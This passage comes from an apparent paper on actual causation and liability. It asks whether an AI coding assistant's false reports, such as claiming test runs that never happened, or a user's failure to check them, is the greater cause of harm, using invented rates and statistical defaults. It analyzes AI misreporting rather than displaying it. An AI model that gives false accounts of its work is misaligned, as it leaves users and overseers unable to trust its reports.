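People who keep statistical defaults could guard against manipulation by fixing the default before anything goes wrong. A contract might set the default as the rate of false reports per coding job for this version over the previous three months, along with the rate at which the customer's staff failed to check. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) argues that a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident must be able to justify the causal model, and that the opponent must know which attacks on it are legitimate. Agreeing on a default in advance would help with both.

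A reference class fixed in advance can fit the eventual case badly. A default based on models before GPT-5.1 would have given calculator hacking a rate of zero, and a new version has no three-month record. A developer could also dilute the class with trivial coding turns. If it added 5,000 of these, with no false reports, to the 5,000 turns in our invented records, the false-report rate would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. Fixing the default in advance also means that the parties argue about the class during the negotiation, when the developer probably knows much more than the customer.

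We could also report the verdict under several defaults. Of the four invented defaults used earlier, only the high-pressure one made the user's failure to check the greater cause, and even that verdict reverses if hurried users fail to check 90% of the time. It may be clearer to say that the report is the greater cause unless false reports are more common than failures to check in the classes we use. Readers can then see what they would have to believe to reach the opposite verdict.

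Reporting the verdict under each default is honest, and it may be enough when the defaults agree. When they disagree, a court or an insurer is left without a decision. Counting how many defaults favor each side won't help, because anyone can raise one side's count by adding several similar defaults. Someone also has to decide which defaults belong on the list, and a single implausible one can make a secure verdict look uncertain.

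The last reply, which Livengood and colleagues recommend, is to settle the question with a prescriptive norm. Under a strict rule against false reports, the assistant's record no longer affects the report's score, so the record can't excuse a false report.

Rules don't always separate the causes, though. If company policy also requires users to check every report, both acts break a rule and the two causes tie with scores close to 1. When either of two false statements would have been enough to cause the outcome, a strict rule against both would bring both $\kappa$ scores close to zero, presumably the opposite of what the rule's author wanted. Beckers and Vennekens's measure avoids this and gives both sources a score close to 1.

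A rule that forbids deception as such can also make the reasoning circular. To know that the assistant broke the rule, we have to know that its report was a deception, and therefore that the report caused the user's decision in the required way. If that causal claim depends on the rule, we have assumed what we set out to show. A rule against reporting a test run that never happened avoids this circularity, because anyone with the command log can check whether the assistant broke it.
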